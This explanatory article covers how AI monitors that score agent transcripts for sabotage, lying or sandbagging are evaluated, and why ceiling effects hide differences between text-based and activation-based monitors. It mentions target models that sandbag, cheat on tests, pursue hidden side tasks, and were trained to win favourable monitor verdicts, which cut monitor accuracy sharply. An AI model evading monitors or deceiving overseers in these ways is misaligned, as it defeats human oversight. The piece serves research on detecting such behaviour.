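# Ceiling effects in evaluations of AI monitors

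## What is compared when AI monitors are evaluated?

An AI monitor is a system that reads a record of what another AI has done and scores how likely the record is to contain a specified misbehaviour, such as sabotaging a task or lying to the user. AI agents now carry out long tasks with little human attention, and people cannot read every record. To choose between the many ways of building a monitor, researchers run each monitor on the same test records, some with misbehaviour and some without, and compare the scores.

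Suppose one monitor catches 98 of 100 misbehaving transcripts and a second, built by a different method, catches 99. These counts alone don't show whether the second method is better. The monitors disagree on at most three transcripts, and perhaps on only one, so a rerun could reverse their order. It could also be that the second method is far better on hard cases but the test contained almost none. This is typical of a ceiling effect, in which scores are so close to the maximum that real differences between methods no longer show.

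### The parts of a test

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with all the usual parts. The target model, the AI whose behaviour the monitor watches, worked as an agent in a software environment with tools. It always had a harmless main task, and in some runs the researchers also told it to pursue a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. Each run produced a transcript of steps in which the model reasons, calls a tool and gets a result. There were 700 runs from SHADE-Arena and 3,140 from BashArena, both collections of scenarios.

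The labels record which cases really are misbehaviour. In this test, a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, judged whether each step served the main task or the side task. Every step from the first side-task action onwards counted as misbehaving. Earlier steps, and all steps of the honest runs, counted as innocent. Each case is therefore a single step, so a monitor that raises the alarm one step late loses credit for the step it missed. If whole transcripts were scored instead, the same monitor would count as fully successful.

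The reader is the language model inside the monitor. In one of the monitors that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, the reader was Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. It read the transcript up to a given step and gave that step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. A monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds a set threshold. The researchers set each monitor's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores for innocent steps, so every monitor raised a false alarm on about 1% of them.

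Mistakes in the labels limit what a monitor can score. If two of the 100 "misbehaving" transcripts in the opening example are actually innocent, a perfect monitor flags 98, and the monitor that scored 99 got its extra point by wrongly flagging an innocent one. Headroom is the difference between the baseline's score and the highest score attainable without error, which is 98 here, so the first monitor has none.

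Labels can also be wrong by chance. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI tests that put the same question to a target model 30 times with an intervention, such as a hint, and 30 times without it. If the behaviour of interest rises from 20% of answers to 70%, the intervention accounts for 50 of those 70 points. If the intervention has no effect, a monitor has nothing to detect, but noise alone will make the effect look positive on about half of such questions. In a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), the monitoring score appeared to drop late in a training run. Guan and colleagues traced the drop to questions on which the target model was not sandbagging. To correct for this, they use 60% of the samples to decide whether a question counts and the remaining 40% to compute the score.

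### The rates, from one table of counts

To work out the usual measures, add 200 innocent transcripts to the opening example and let each monitor wrongly flag ten of them.

| | First monitor | Second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving, flagged | 98 | 99 |
| Misbehaving, missed | 2 | 1 |
| Innocent, flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Innocent, left unflagged | 190 | 190 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of misbehaving cases that the monitor flags, which is 98/100 = 0.98 for the first monitor and 0.99 for the second. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent cases that it flags, which is 10/200 = 0.05 for both. Both rates are needed to judge a monitor, since one that flags everything has perfect recall.

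Two measures combine them. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of innocent cases left unflagged:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + (1 − FPR)) / 2

For the first monitor this is (0.98 + 0.95)/2 = 0.965, and for the second 0.970. The other measure, g-mean², multiplies the same two shares:

g-mean² = TPR × (1 − FPR)

That gives 0.931 and 0.941. The name comes from the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports the geometric mean itself, without squaring it. A monitor that flags everything gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a g-mean² of 0. For the same balanced accuracy, g-mean² is also lower when the two rates being multiplied are further apart. A monitor that catches 60% of misbehaviour with no false alarms and one that catches 80% with a 20% false alarm rate both have a balanced accuracy of 0.8, but the first has a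 g-mean² of 0.60 and the second 0.64. Guan and colleagues use g-mean² as their main measure, and in the intervention tests they correct it for the share of the behaviour that the intervention caused. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent language model, follows their method.

All of these measures depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen misbehaving case has a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. With 100 misbehaving and 200 innocent transcripts, there are 20,000 pairs of one misbehaving and one innocent transcript. An AUROC of 0.98 means that the monitor orders 19,600 of these pairs correctly if there are no ties.

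The monitor's recall at a low FPR depends on which 400 pairs it gets wrong. If two misbehaving transcripts score below every innocent one and all other pairs are ranked correctly, the monitor can catch 98% of the misbehaviour at a 1% FPR. If instead four innocent transcripts score above every misbehaving one, the AUROC is still 0.98, but recall at a 1% FPR is zero. That FPR permits only two false alarms, so the threshold has to be above the other two innocent transcripts, and therefore above every misbehaving one.

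Real monitors show milder versions of this. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) compares two monitors with AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.945. With thresholds meant to hold the FPR to 5%, the first caught 38% of the misbehaving cases and the second 50%. With thresholds meant for 10%, the first was slightly ahead, 67% to 65%, but it raised more than twice as many false alarms, because neither threshold produced exactly the intended FPR. The paper also describes a training change that lowered one monitor's AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its recall from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A variant aimed at a 5% FPR failed badly, so the change does not reliably improve monitors, but the result shows that AUROC and recall can move in opposite directions.

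Hollinsworth and colleagues found a larger gap of this kind, which a reader who saw only the AUROCs could easily have missed. Their best activation-based monitor reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text monitor that read only actions. On one target model, Qwen3.5-397B, at a 1% FPR, one of their activation-based monitors flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the misbehaving steps than the Kimi K3 monitor.

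The monitor itself also adds noise, since a language model that samples its output at random can score the same transcript differently from one run to the next. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) measured this noise by rerunning a selection of monitors. It was small compared with the differences between monitors for partial AUROC, which counts only low false-positive rates (here up to 20%), but often large for a version of AUROC on a logarithmic scale. Even the smaller noise could determine which of two monitors ranks higher when their results differ by a single transcript.

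### What differs between two monitors

Much of the research varies what the reader sees. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses three scopes that recur across the field:

- An action-only monitor sees what the target model does, meaning its tool calls and their results, or its final answer, without the reasoning behind them.
- A chain-of-thought-only monitor sees the reasoning text that the target model writes before it answers or acts, without the answer or action.
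- An all-messages monitor sees both.

What each type of monitor sees varies slightly from study to study. The monitors in *The First Few Tokens Matter* read the chain of thought together with the context of the task, while the action-only monitors of Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see the target model's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* withholds the model's reasoning from monitors in its main tests because the reasoning may be unavailable in practice or may misrepresent what the model is doing.

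How much could a wider scope help? *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a definition. Let α_CoT be the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the chain of thought, and α_Prompt the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. The uplift is

δ = α_CoT − α_Prompt

If a monitor can reach 97% accuracy from the prompt alone, δ cannot exceed three percentage points, however revealing the reasoning is. Actual monitors fall short of the best possible one, so a measured gain depends on the monitor as well as on the text.

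All three scopes belong to text-only monitors, also called black-box monitors. Activation-based, or white-box, monitors use the target model's activations, the numbers its network computes internally as it processes text. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) makes the same distinction. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. The simplest is a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one text position. The largest in *Telling FIBS* is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many positions. Probes need much less compute to run than a second large language model, which is a reason to use them even when they score no higher.

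Monitors also differ in which model does the reading. Guan and colleagues point out that successful monitoring requires the relevant information to be available and the monitor to be able to interpret it. A reader's existing knowledge can fill gaps in the text. For example, a target model that multiplies long numbers may leave the step 2 × 2 = 4 out of its written reasoning, but a reader that has learned this product can still follow the calculation. This is one reason a strong reader may do well under almost any method. Practical problems can still make a strong reader do poorly. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as readers through their providers' commercial interfaces, and both did worse than the best open-weight readers because the providers blocked many of the requests.

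Evaluations also compare the help that a monitor gets, which can be instructions, worked examples, a debate between two other models, or a well-chosen question. The probes in *Telling FIBS* add a question to the transcript, such as whether the target model did anything that the user did not ask for, and read the activations over a supplied "yes" or "no". The choice of question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen3.5 target model, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more.

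When a comparison changes several of these things at once, it is hard to tell which one produced the result. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested monitors on 1,995 calls to a target model, each labeled for whether the model leaked a secret. Two text readers that were given the model's reasoning, with the secret masked, had AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.36. A probe on the same stretch of reasoning reached 0.93, so the signal was there. But only the probe had been trained for this task, and the reader that scored 0.36 was GPT-5-nano, a small model. The experiment doesn't show how well a strong reader would have done with the same text.

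### Ceilings and floors

Psychologists have long dealt with this problem in tests of people. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, say that a ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that a substantial proportion of people get the maximum score. A floor effect is the reverse: the test is so hard that many get the minimum. If y* is a person's true score and b is the highest score on the scale, the test records

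y = y* when y* is below b, and y = b otherwise

Everyone whose true score is above the ceiling, b, gets the same recorded score, so the recorded average is too low and the spread too narrow. If true scores are normally distributed and a fifth of the people are at the ceiling, the recorded average is about 0.11 standard deviations below the true one, and the recorded variance is about 69% of the true variance.

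A ceiling can do worse damage to a comparison. If two groups' true averages differ by half a standard deviation and the test's maximum equals the weaker group's average, the recorded averages differ by only 0.2 standard deviations. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, simulated many such cases and found that ceilings hid both differences between groups and interactions, which are differences between differences. For example, there is an interaction if the chain of thought helps a weak reader more than a strong one.

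Some health researchers use 15% of people reaching the maximum score as the threshold for a ceiling effect. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* applies this threshold to a 126-point scale of patients' everyday functioning. The threshold does not carry over directly to monitors. In the opening example, the two monitors are the only test-takers, and the transcripts are the questions. Neither monitor has a perfect score, but the test has almost no questions left on which the second could do better than the first.

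Wang and Li distinguish a ceiling from a true limit on performance, where the highest recorded score is also the best a person can do. For monitors, which of the two applies depends on what one wants to know. On its own, 98% recall at a 5% FPR is an informative and rather encouraging result about transcripts like those in the test. It becomes a ceiling when someone uses it to rank two methods in general, because the ranking is supposed to hold for harder transcripts too, and the methods may perform very differently on those. A floor causes the same problem, since two methods that both score near an AUROC of 0.5 may differ a good deal on easier cases or with a better reader.

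High scores on both sides of a comparison do not prove that a ceiling hid a difference. Šimkovic and Träuble describe a dispute over a 2008 study by Schnall, in which people who had just seen words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A replication found no difference between the groups. Schnall replied that no difference could appear because so many participants in the replication had given the most extreme rating. Other researchers reanalysed the data in several ways and mostly disagreed with her. One of them simulated ratings with a similar ceiling and an effect as large as the original one, and found that a standard test would still have detected the effect 70 to 84% of the time.

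## Why does a strong reader make different methods score alike?

Two monitors can tie near the top of the scale for two unrelated reasons. Under compression, one monitor is better, but scores rise so little near the maximum that its advantage looks tiny. Under redundancy, the text that both monitors read is already enough to decide every case, so giving one of them extra evidence cannot improve its verdicts. A strong reader makes both more likely, and the scores can look the same either way.

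### How the scale flattens near the top

Compression is easiest to see with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise. Suppose that a monitor gives every transcript a suspicion score. The scores of innocent transcripts vary around some average, and those of misbehaving transcripts vary around a higher one. Separation, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The simplest version of the theory assumes that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same spread. Under that assumption, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain, one pair of rates is enough to calculate d′:

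d′ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. In their example, d′ is 2 and the threshold is half a standard deviation above the average for noise. A monitor like this would flag 93.3% of misbehaving transcripts and 30.9% of innocent ones. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation would lower those rates to 69.1% and 6.7%, but d′ would still be 2 because only the monitor's readiness to raise an alarm would have changed.

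Now fix the FPR instead. Let z be the height of the threshold above the innocent average, which is 1.645 standard deviations for an FPR of 5%. The misbehaving average is d′ above the innocent one, so

recall = Φ(d′ − z)

The same model gives AUROC as Φ(d′/√2). Together the two formulas produce these values:

| d′ | Recall at 5% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 26.0% | 9.2% | 0.760 |
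| 1.5 | 44.2% | 20.4% | 0.856 |
| 2.0 | 63.9% | 37.2% | 0.921 |
| 2.5 | 80.4% | 56.9% | 0.961 |
| 3.0 | 91.2% | 75.0% | 0.983 |
| 3.5 | 96.8% | 88.0% | 0.993 |
| 4.0 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 0.998 |

Suppose that access to the chain of thought adds 0.5 to a monitor's d′. With a weak reader, d′ might rise from 1.0 to 1.5, which would raise recall at a 5% FPR from 26% to 44%, an easily noticed gain of 18 points. With a strong reader, d′ might rise from 3.5 to 4.0, which would raise recall from 96.8% to 99.1%. The same improvement in separation then produces a gain in recall about one eighth as large.

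A strong reader makes different methods score alike because the scores of misbehaving transcripts follow a bell curve, which is thin at its ends. Raising d′ shifts this curve up past a fixed threshold, and recall grows by the share of transcripts that cross it. At a recall of 50%, the threshold runs through the middle of the curve, so a small shift carries many transcripts across. At a recall of 97%, only the thin lower tail is still below the threshold, so the same shift adds little. AUROC flattens even more, gaining 0.095 when d′ rises from 1.0 to 1.5 but only 0.004 when it rises from 3.5 to 4.0.

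The two monitors in the earlier example, which caught 98 and 99 of 100 misbehaving transcripts at a 5% FPR, have d′ values of 3.70 and 3.97. The same difference in d′ would raise a monitor's recall from 50% to about 61%. The second monitor's lead is no more trustworthy in d′ than in recall, because the conversion magnifies the noise along with the signal. If the first monitor had missed one more transcript, its d′ would have dropped by 0.17.

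A perfect score causes worse trouble, since Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. One of several corrections that Stanislaw and Todorov describe is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of misbehaving and innocent transcripts. With this correction, a monitor that catches all 100 misbehaving transcripts and flags 10 of 200 innocent ones has a d′ of 4.2. If it catches all 1,000 and flags 100 of 2,000, its d′ is 4.9. Recall is perfect and the FPR is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the size of the test.

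Whether d′ is the right scale depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what a method adds, and whether it would add as much on harder cases, has reason to prefer d′. Someone who will use the monitor only on cases like those in the test cares about the number of misses. Out of 10,000 misbehaving transcripts, the strong reader would miss 318 with a d′ of 3.5 and 93 with a d′ of 4.0, a reduction of about 70%. The weak reader's 18-point gain removes only a quarter of its misses.

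The assumption of equal spread is doubtful, at least for people. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, reanalysed 11 datasets in which 1,152 people reported whether they had seen a faint pattern or letter. The standard deviation of the internal signal was about 1.4 to 1.5 times as large when the target was present. Ordinary d′ averaged 1.85, but measures that allowed for the unequal spread averaged 1.36 and 1.43. Ordinary d′ overstated ability the most for observers with cautious thresholds.

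Airport baggage screeners, who are in effect human monitors, show the same pattern. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) asked 31 professional screeners to inspect 128 images once with their normal standards and once with instructions to raise the alarm more readily, in either order. Ordinary d′ fell when the screeners raised the alarm more readily, although their eyesight and training had not changed. A version of d′ that assumed the evidence was more spread out for bags with prohibited items stayed constant. The evidence may be more spread out for these bags because some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others. Misbehavior is also harder to spot in some transcripts than in others, so the same is probably true of AI monitors.

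The one-eighth figure assumes equal spreads, but recall also flattens near 100% when the spreads differ. Suppose that scores for misbehaving transcripts have a standard deviation 1.67 times that for innocent ones, which is roughly what the screeners' results imply. Raising the misbehaving average from 1.0 to 1.5 then adds 11.6 points of recall at a 5% FPR, and raising it from 3.5 to 4.0 adds 5.4, about half as much instead of one eighth. However, recall at those higher averages is only 87% to 92%. Once it reaches 97%, the curve is as flat relative to its middle as it was with equal spreads.

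### When the text already settles the case

When a target model writes computer programs and a label records whether each program cheats on its tests, anyone who fully understands a program can work out its label. Such a reader would learn nothing more about the label from the reasoning that led to the program, even if that reasoning is very revealing.

Information theory gives an exact version of this. Let Y be the label, T the text that the baseline monitor reads, and E the extra evidence, such as a chain of thought or a set of activations. The conditional entropy H(Y | T) measures the uncertainty about the label that remains after reading T. Conditional mutual information is the amount by which E reduces that uncertainty:

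I(Y; E | T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | T, E)

If T determines Y, then H(Y | T) is zero, so E has no uncertainty left to reduce and I(Y; E | T) is zero. I(Y; E | T) can also be zero when the label remains uncertain. For instance, a summary of a transcript adds no information for a perfect reader who has the transcript, however ambiguous the transcript is. Redundancy can therefore make two monitors score the same at 70% accuracy as well as at 99%.

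*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* builds this kind of redundancy into its model of the target. A prompt X leads to a chain of thought Z, the two together lead to an output O, and the label Y depends only on the prompt and the output. Therefore I(Y; Z | X, O) = 0, which means that a perfect monitor with access to the prompt and the output gains nothing from the chain of thought. This result follows from how the paper defines the label, not from an experiment.

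The paper's uplift, δ, is a gain in accuracy over a weaker baseline, the best possible monitor that reads the prompt alone. The paper proves that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

with information in natural-logarithm units. If the chain of thought carries 0.005 units about the label beyond what the prompt reveals, it can add at most 10 percentage points of accuracy. With 0.0002 units it can add at most two. The proof has three steps. The best monitor always chooses the likelier label, so its accuracy can rise by no more than the chain of thought shifts the label's probabilities. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how large a shift a given amount of information can produce. Averaging over all prompts and chains of thought then gives the bound.

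The same proof limits how much any extra evidence E can add to any baseline text T, with T replacing X and E replacing Z. But the uplift can depend heavily on the baseline. In the paper's model, a chain of thought may have a large uplift over the prompt and none over the prompt and output together. Most comparisons of monitors concern uplift over the prompt and output, because their baseline monitor is shown what the target model did.

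A chain of thought can also contain a lot of information about the output but none about the label. For example, it may reveal which sorting method a program will use but not whether the program cheats. The paper proves that information about the output is necessary but not sufficient for uplift.

The assumption that the label depends only on the prompt and output is reasonable when the label is whether a program cheats. It is much less reasonable when the label concerns how the target model reached its answer, such as whether a hint influenced it or whether it knew it was being tested, because the same answer can be innocent in one run and misbehaviour in another. The paper acknowledges that its model may not cover such cases.

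Agent tests can also contain cases where the actions alone don't show which label is correct. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* compared monitors with and without access to the target model's reasoning. Access helped when the model explicitly revealed its side task in its reasoning and the tool calls contained no evidence of it. We would expect a gain in these cases if the redundancy argument is right.

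Real readers are imperfect, though, and can gain from evidence that is redundant in theory. A sabotaged program may contain everything needed to detect the sabotage, but an expert may need an hour to work it out. If the chain of thought mentions the sabotage in one plain sentence, a weak reader will do far better with it than with the program alone. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* notes that its own analysis is limited in this way, because mutual information measures what information a text contains and ignores how hard that information is to extract.

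### What more data can and cannot fix

Compression shrinks the difference between methods' scores but doesn't remove it, so a better measurement can recover it. A stricter threshold can widen the gap. In the equal-spread model, raising d′ from 3.5 to 4.0 adds 2.3 points of recall at a 5% FPR, 7.3 at 1% and 16 at 0.1%. More test cases also help by reducing the noise around a small gap, though the number needed can be large. A monitor that gives scores from 0 to 100 also allows finer comparisons than one that gives only a yes or no.

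A coarse measure can even hide a gain completely. Suppose that 10% of runs are misbehaving and the prompt gives no clue which ones. In a fifth of the runs, the chain of thought raises the probability of misbehaviour to 30%, and in the rest it lowers it to 5%. "Innocent" is always the more likely label, so the best monitor has an accuracy of 90% with or without the chain of thought, and δ is zero. The chain of thought is still informative, because a monitor that ranked runs by these probabilities would have an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.5 without it.

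None of this helps when the extra evidence is redundant on the cases in the test. Adding more cases of the same kind will only show more precisely that the evidence adds nothing. A stricter threshold won't make two perfect readers score differently either, because they separate the cases equally well. The only remedy is to test on cases where the baseline text doesn't determine the label and the extra evidence might.

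Most test sets probably include some cases where the transcript is enough to identify misbehavior and some where it isn't. Suppose it is enough in 90% of the misbehaving cases, and a strong reader catches all of these. In the other 10%, extra evidence raises recall from 50% to 80%. Overall recall then rises only from 95% to 98%. A larger test set would measure that 3-point gain more precisely, but the 30-point gain would show up only if the cases that need extra evidence were scored separately.

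Whether a case leaves room for methods to score differently depends on the target model as well as the task. In the programming experiments of *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, the same reader judged chains of thought from target models trained in different ways. It was right about 92% of the time when the training rewarded only success at the task, and 28% when the training also rewarded a favourable verdict from the monitor. The tasks were the same, so a test set made from the first model's runs would have been a poor guide to the reader's accuracy on the second's.

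A tie can also occur when a reader fails to use good evidence. The same paper tested whether some target models were copying their final output into their chains of thought, by deleting the copied passages and running the monitor again. On mathematics problems, the monitor's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.0%. Because both scores are so close to 100%, the near-tie could reflect compression, redundancy or both.

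In another task, the target model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. Accuracy was 51.2% before the deletion and 51.6% after, far from the ceiling. The copied text also wasn't obviously redundant, since in about half of the runs it included the complete final translation, which the label was about. But the reader was a small model instructed to look for bad intentions in the reasoning, not to check the translation, so it may have had the decisive evidence and not used it.

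### Why stronger readers bring on both

A stronger reader is better at following long programs, connecting a remark at the start of a transcript with an action near the end, and noticing small inconsistencies. This raises d′ for every method that uses the reader and moves them all towards the flat part of the curve, where differences in recall shrink even if each method keeps its full advantage in d′. Some published results on debate flatten at the end in this way.

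A stronger reader also makes the methods themselves more similar in accuracy. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* divides a chain-of-thought monitor's shortcomings into an information gap, where the monitor fails to predict what output will follow from the reasoning, and elicitation error, where it misjudges an output even when it knows what the output is. A monitor with neither would be as accurate as the best possible monitor of the same text. Two methods that give the reader the same text but different instructions or worked examples therefore have the same upper limit on accuracy. A stronger reader makes fewer mistakes under either method, so both approach that limit and the choice between them matters less.

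Instructions can matter a great deal with a weak reader. In one of the paper's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, wrongly flagged 53.1% of honest mathematics solutions. After the researchers rewrote its instructions to describe the specific form of cheating and require clear evidence of it, the FPR fell to 13.4%. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had an FPR of 9.6% on the same examples with its own instructions. Part of Llama's improvement may be a change of threshold, since a reader that demands clear evidence will flag fewer cases of every kind, and we can't distinguish this from a gain in d′ without the matching recall. The researchers also tuned the instructions on these same examples, which makes the improvement look larger than it would on new ones. Still, a reader that rarely made this mistake would have had little room to improve with new instructions.

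Stronger readers also know more, and their knowledge can replace evidence that a weaker reader would need. If K is the reader's own knowledge, the relevant quantity is I(Y; E | T, K), which can be zero even when I(Y; E | T) is not. Suppose that a target model tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together when they are not, and its chain of thought shows that it knew this. A reader with no medical knowledge needs the chain of thought to catch the lie, but a reader that knows about the interaction can see that the answer is false. If every false answer in the test is a lie, the second reader can label the answer correctly without the chain of thought. In real use, some false answers are honest mistakes, so the chain of thought would again help it identify the lies. One experiment on activation-based monitors ran into this problem.

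The baggage study provides a human example of this. To create two levels of difficulty, Sterchi and colleagues used prohibited items that the screeners knew from training for half of the threats and new items for the rest. The X-ray image of a familiar knife contains no more information than that of an unfamiliar one, but the screener has more knowledge to interpret it with. A large language model can draw on far more knowledge when it reads a transcript, and the people who design a test may not know which cases it can solve from memory.

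A stronger reader can do only so much with a text that holds little evidence. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* studied target models that run their internal state through the same layers several times. For one of these models with four passes, action-only monitoring scored 95.6% on a task about legal judgments and 4.2% on one about health. Across the tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought scored much higher than action-only ones. On the legal task, however, they could have improved on the action-only score by at most 4.4 points.

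## Do activation-based monitors add anything to a strong reader of the text?

In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran Aletheia's Quest, a month-long contest in which 19 teams built detectors of AI lies. In the text-only track, a detector could use the transcript and query both the target model and a separate, weaker reader, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the activation-based track, it could also use the target model's internal states. EleutherAI, a research group that led both tracks for most of the month, published its scores and those of the organisers' baselines.

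The labels depended on what the target model believed. The organisers put a question to the model several times without any pressure to lie. If the model later contradicted its consistent answer, they counted that statement as a lie. The target models belonged to three families and had 27 to 120 billion parameters. There were two validation sets, Iris and Notus, and the average scores over the three families were:

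| Monitor | AUROC, Iris | AUROC, Notus | Balanced accuracy, Iris | Balanced accuracy, Notus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline text judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.821 | 0.541 |
| EleutherAI, text-only | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.901 | 0.763 |
| EleutherAI, activation-based | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.833 |

EleutherAI's text-only method has the reader answer the user's question itself and split the target model's reply into separate claims. The reader then judges the reply twice, with the options "honest" and "deceptive" in opposite orders, to cancel out any bias towards one position. These steps raised the AUROC of the simple baseline judge by 0.005 on Iris and by 0.33 on Notus. A team that tested only on Iris would have concluded that the extra steps were pointless.

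The gain on Iris is tiny even when measured in d′, so compression doesn't explain it. In the equal-spread model, d′ rose from about 2.5 to 2.6 on Iris and from 0.2 to 1.7 on Notus. The baseline judge had apparently already found nearly everything the better method could find in the Iris transcripts.

Whether Iris had a ceiling also depends on the measure. The baseline's balanced accuracy of 0.821 left room for improvement, but much of the shortfall probably came from a badly placed threshold. In the equal-spread model, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.961 can reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.89. EleutherAI's text-only method raised balanced accuracy on Iris by 0.08 but ranked the transcripts hardly any better than the baseline did.

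The activation-based entry beat the text-only one by 0.021 AUROC on Iris and 0.018 on Notus. Notus, the harder set, revealed a large difference between two text methods but did not widen the gap between text and activations. In d′, the lead was smaller on Notus, at about 0.14 compared with 0.57 on Iris. The 0.07 lead in balanced accuracy on Notus partly reflects the text-only entry's threshold, which fitted that set poorly.

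It isn't clear that activations produced the lead. The entry combined the text-only method with two other signals. For the first, the target model read its own transcript from the viewpoint of an outside auditor, and the detector measured how strongly it preferred "no" to "yes" when asked whether the reply was honest. The target model, which was 3 to 13 times as large as the permitted reader, thus became a second reader of the text. The second signal was a linear probe, used only when the transcript involved tools and the text judge found no checkable claims. On Notus, the combined entry gained 0.060 with Qwen targets and lost 0.018 with Nemotron targets. EleutherAI had noticed that Qwen judged its own conversations well and that this method did not carry over to the other model families.

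A better reader may have helped more than access to internals. In the first week, one team's text-only entry reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 and beat every activation-based entry submitted that week. EleutherAI's entry was at 0.71 at the time. The organisers later disqualified the text-only entry because its reader was stronger than the rules allowed. All of these scores are probably somewhat inflated, since teams could test a new version on the same validation sets every half hour.

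### What a reader can infer from its own knowledge

A text judge can do well even when the label depends on what the target model knows. To find out why, EleutherAI asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each, and kept 60 that the model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. EleutherAI then paired every question with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. That reply is a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest.

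The 120 replies were identical, so nothing in them could distinguish a lie from an honest answer. Three judges from different model families still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question predicted the label better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions on which the judge's knowledge was the same, its ability to spot lies was statistically indistinguishable from chance. The judges were probably using their own knowledge as a stand-in for Gemma's. This works because language models train on much of the same text. When one of the two models did not know an answer, the other also failed about 96% of the time, compared with about 23% over all the questions.

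An activation-based monitor might add information about whether the target model knows the answer, but the test shows that a text reader can often guess this. However, a perfect measure of Gemma's knowledge would score 1 on this set, so the text reader's AUROC of 0.82 leaves room for activations to help. The text reader should also guess less accurately when the target model's knowledge is unusual, for example because its developers have trained it on a secret.

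### Monitoring the original computation and a replay

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, removed differences in knowledge by using the target model itself as the reader. In their main task, the target model read an anecdote and said whether its author was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at one of the two answers. The researchers also ran each case without the hint. They kept only cases in which the model gave the hinted answer q* when it saw the hint. If q_c is its answer without the hint, the label is

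y = 1 if q_c ≠ q*, and y = 0 if q_c = q*

The monitor therefore had to decide whether the hint had changed the answer, which the transcript does not state. It consisted of a small set of extra weights that became active only after the exchange had ended and read the internal states the target model had stored while processing it. The researchers trained separate monitors on states from three altered versions of the transcript, always with the original run's labels. They also tried a much simpler predictor that used only the probabilities the target model gave to the two answers. The AUROCs were:

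| Source of the monitor's evidence | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same text, wrapped as one document | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text, with an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased text | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer probabilities only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

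The original run added between 0.004 and 0.022 AUROC over the two versions that kept the exact text. The 95% confidence intervals include zero for Gemma-4-12B but not for the other three models. The gain is therefore probably real, and compression near the ceiling makes it look smaller than it is. In the equal-spread model, an increase from 0.96 to 0.97 corresponds to a gain of about 0.18 in d′. The same gain in d′ would raise an AUROC of 0.76 to about 0.80, which is still a modest improvement.

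A second task gives a more direct check because scores for one target model, Gemma-4-12B, were well below the ceiling. The target model decided whether to accept a proposed code change, and a planted note urged it to accept. For Gemma-4-12B, the AUROC was 0.80 for the original run and 0.79 for the replay with an added system prompt. The original states therefore added little, even though there was plenty of room for improvement. However, the test sets for this model had only about 326 cases, and the original run's lead over the single-document version was larger, at about 0.05.

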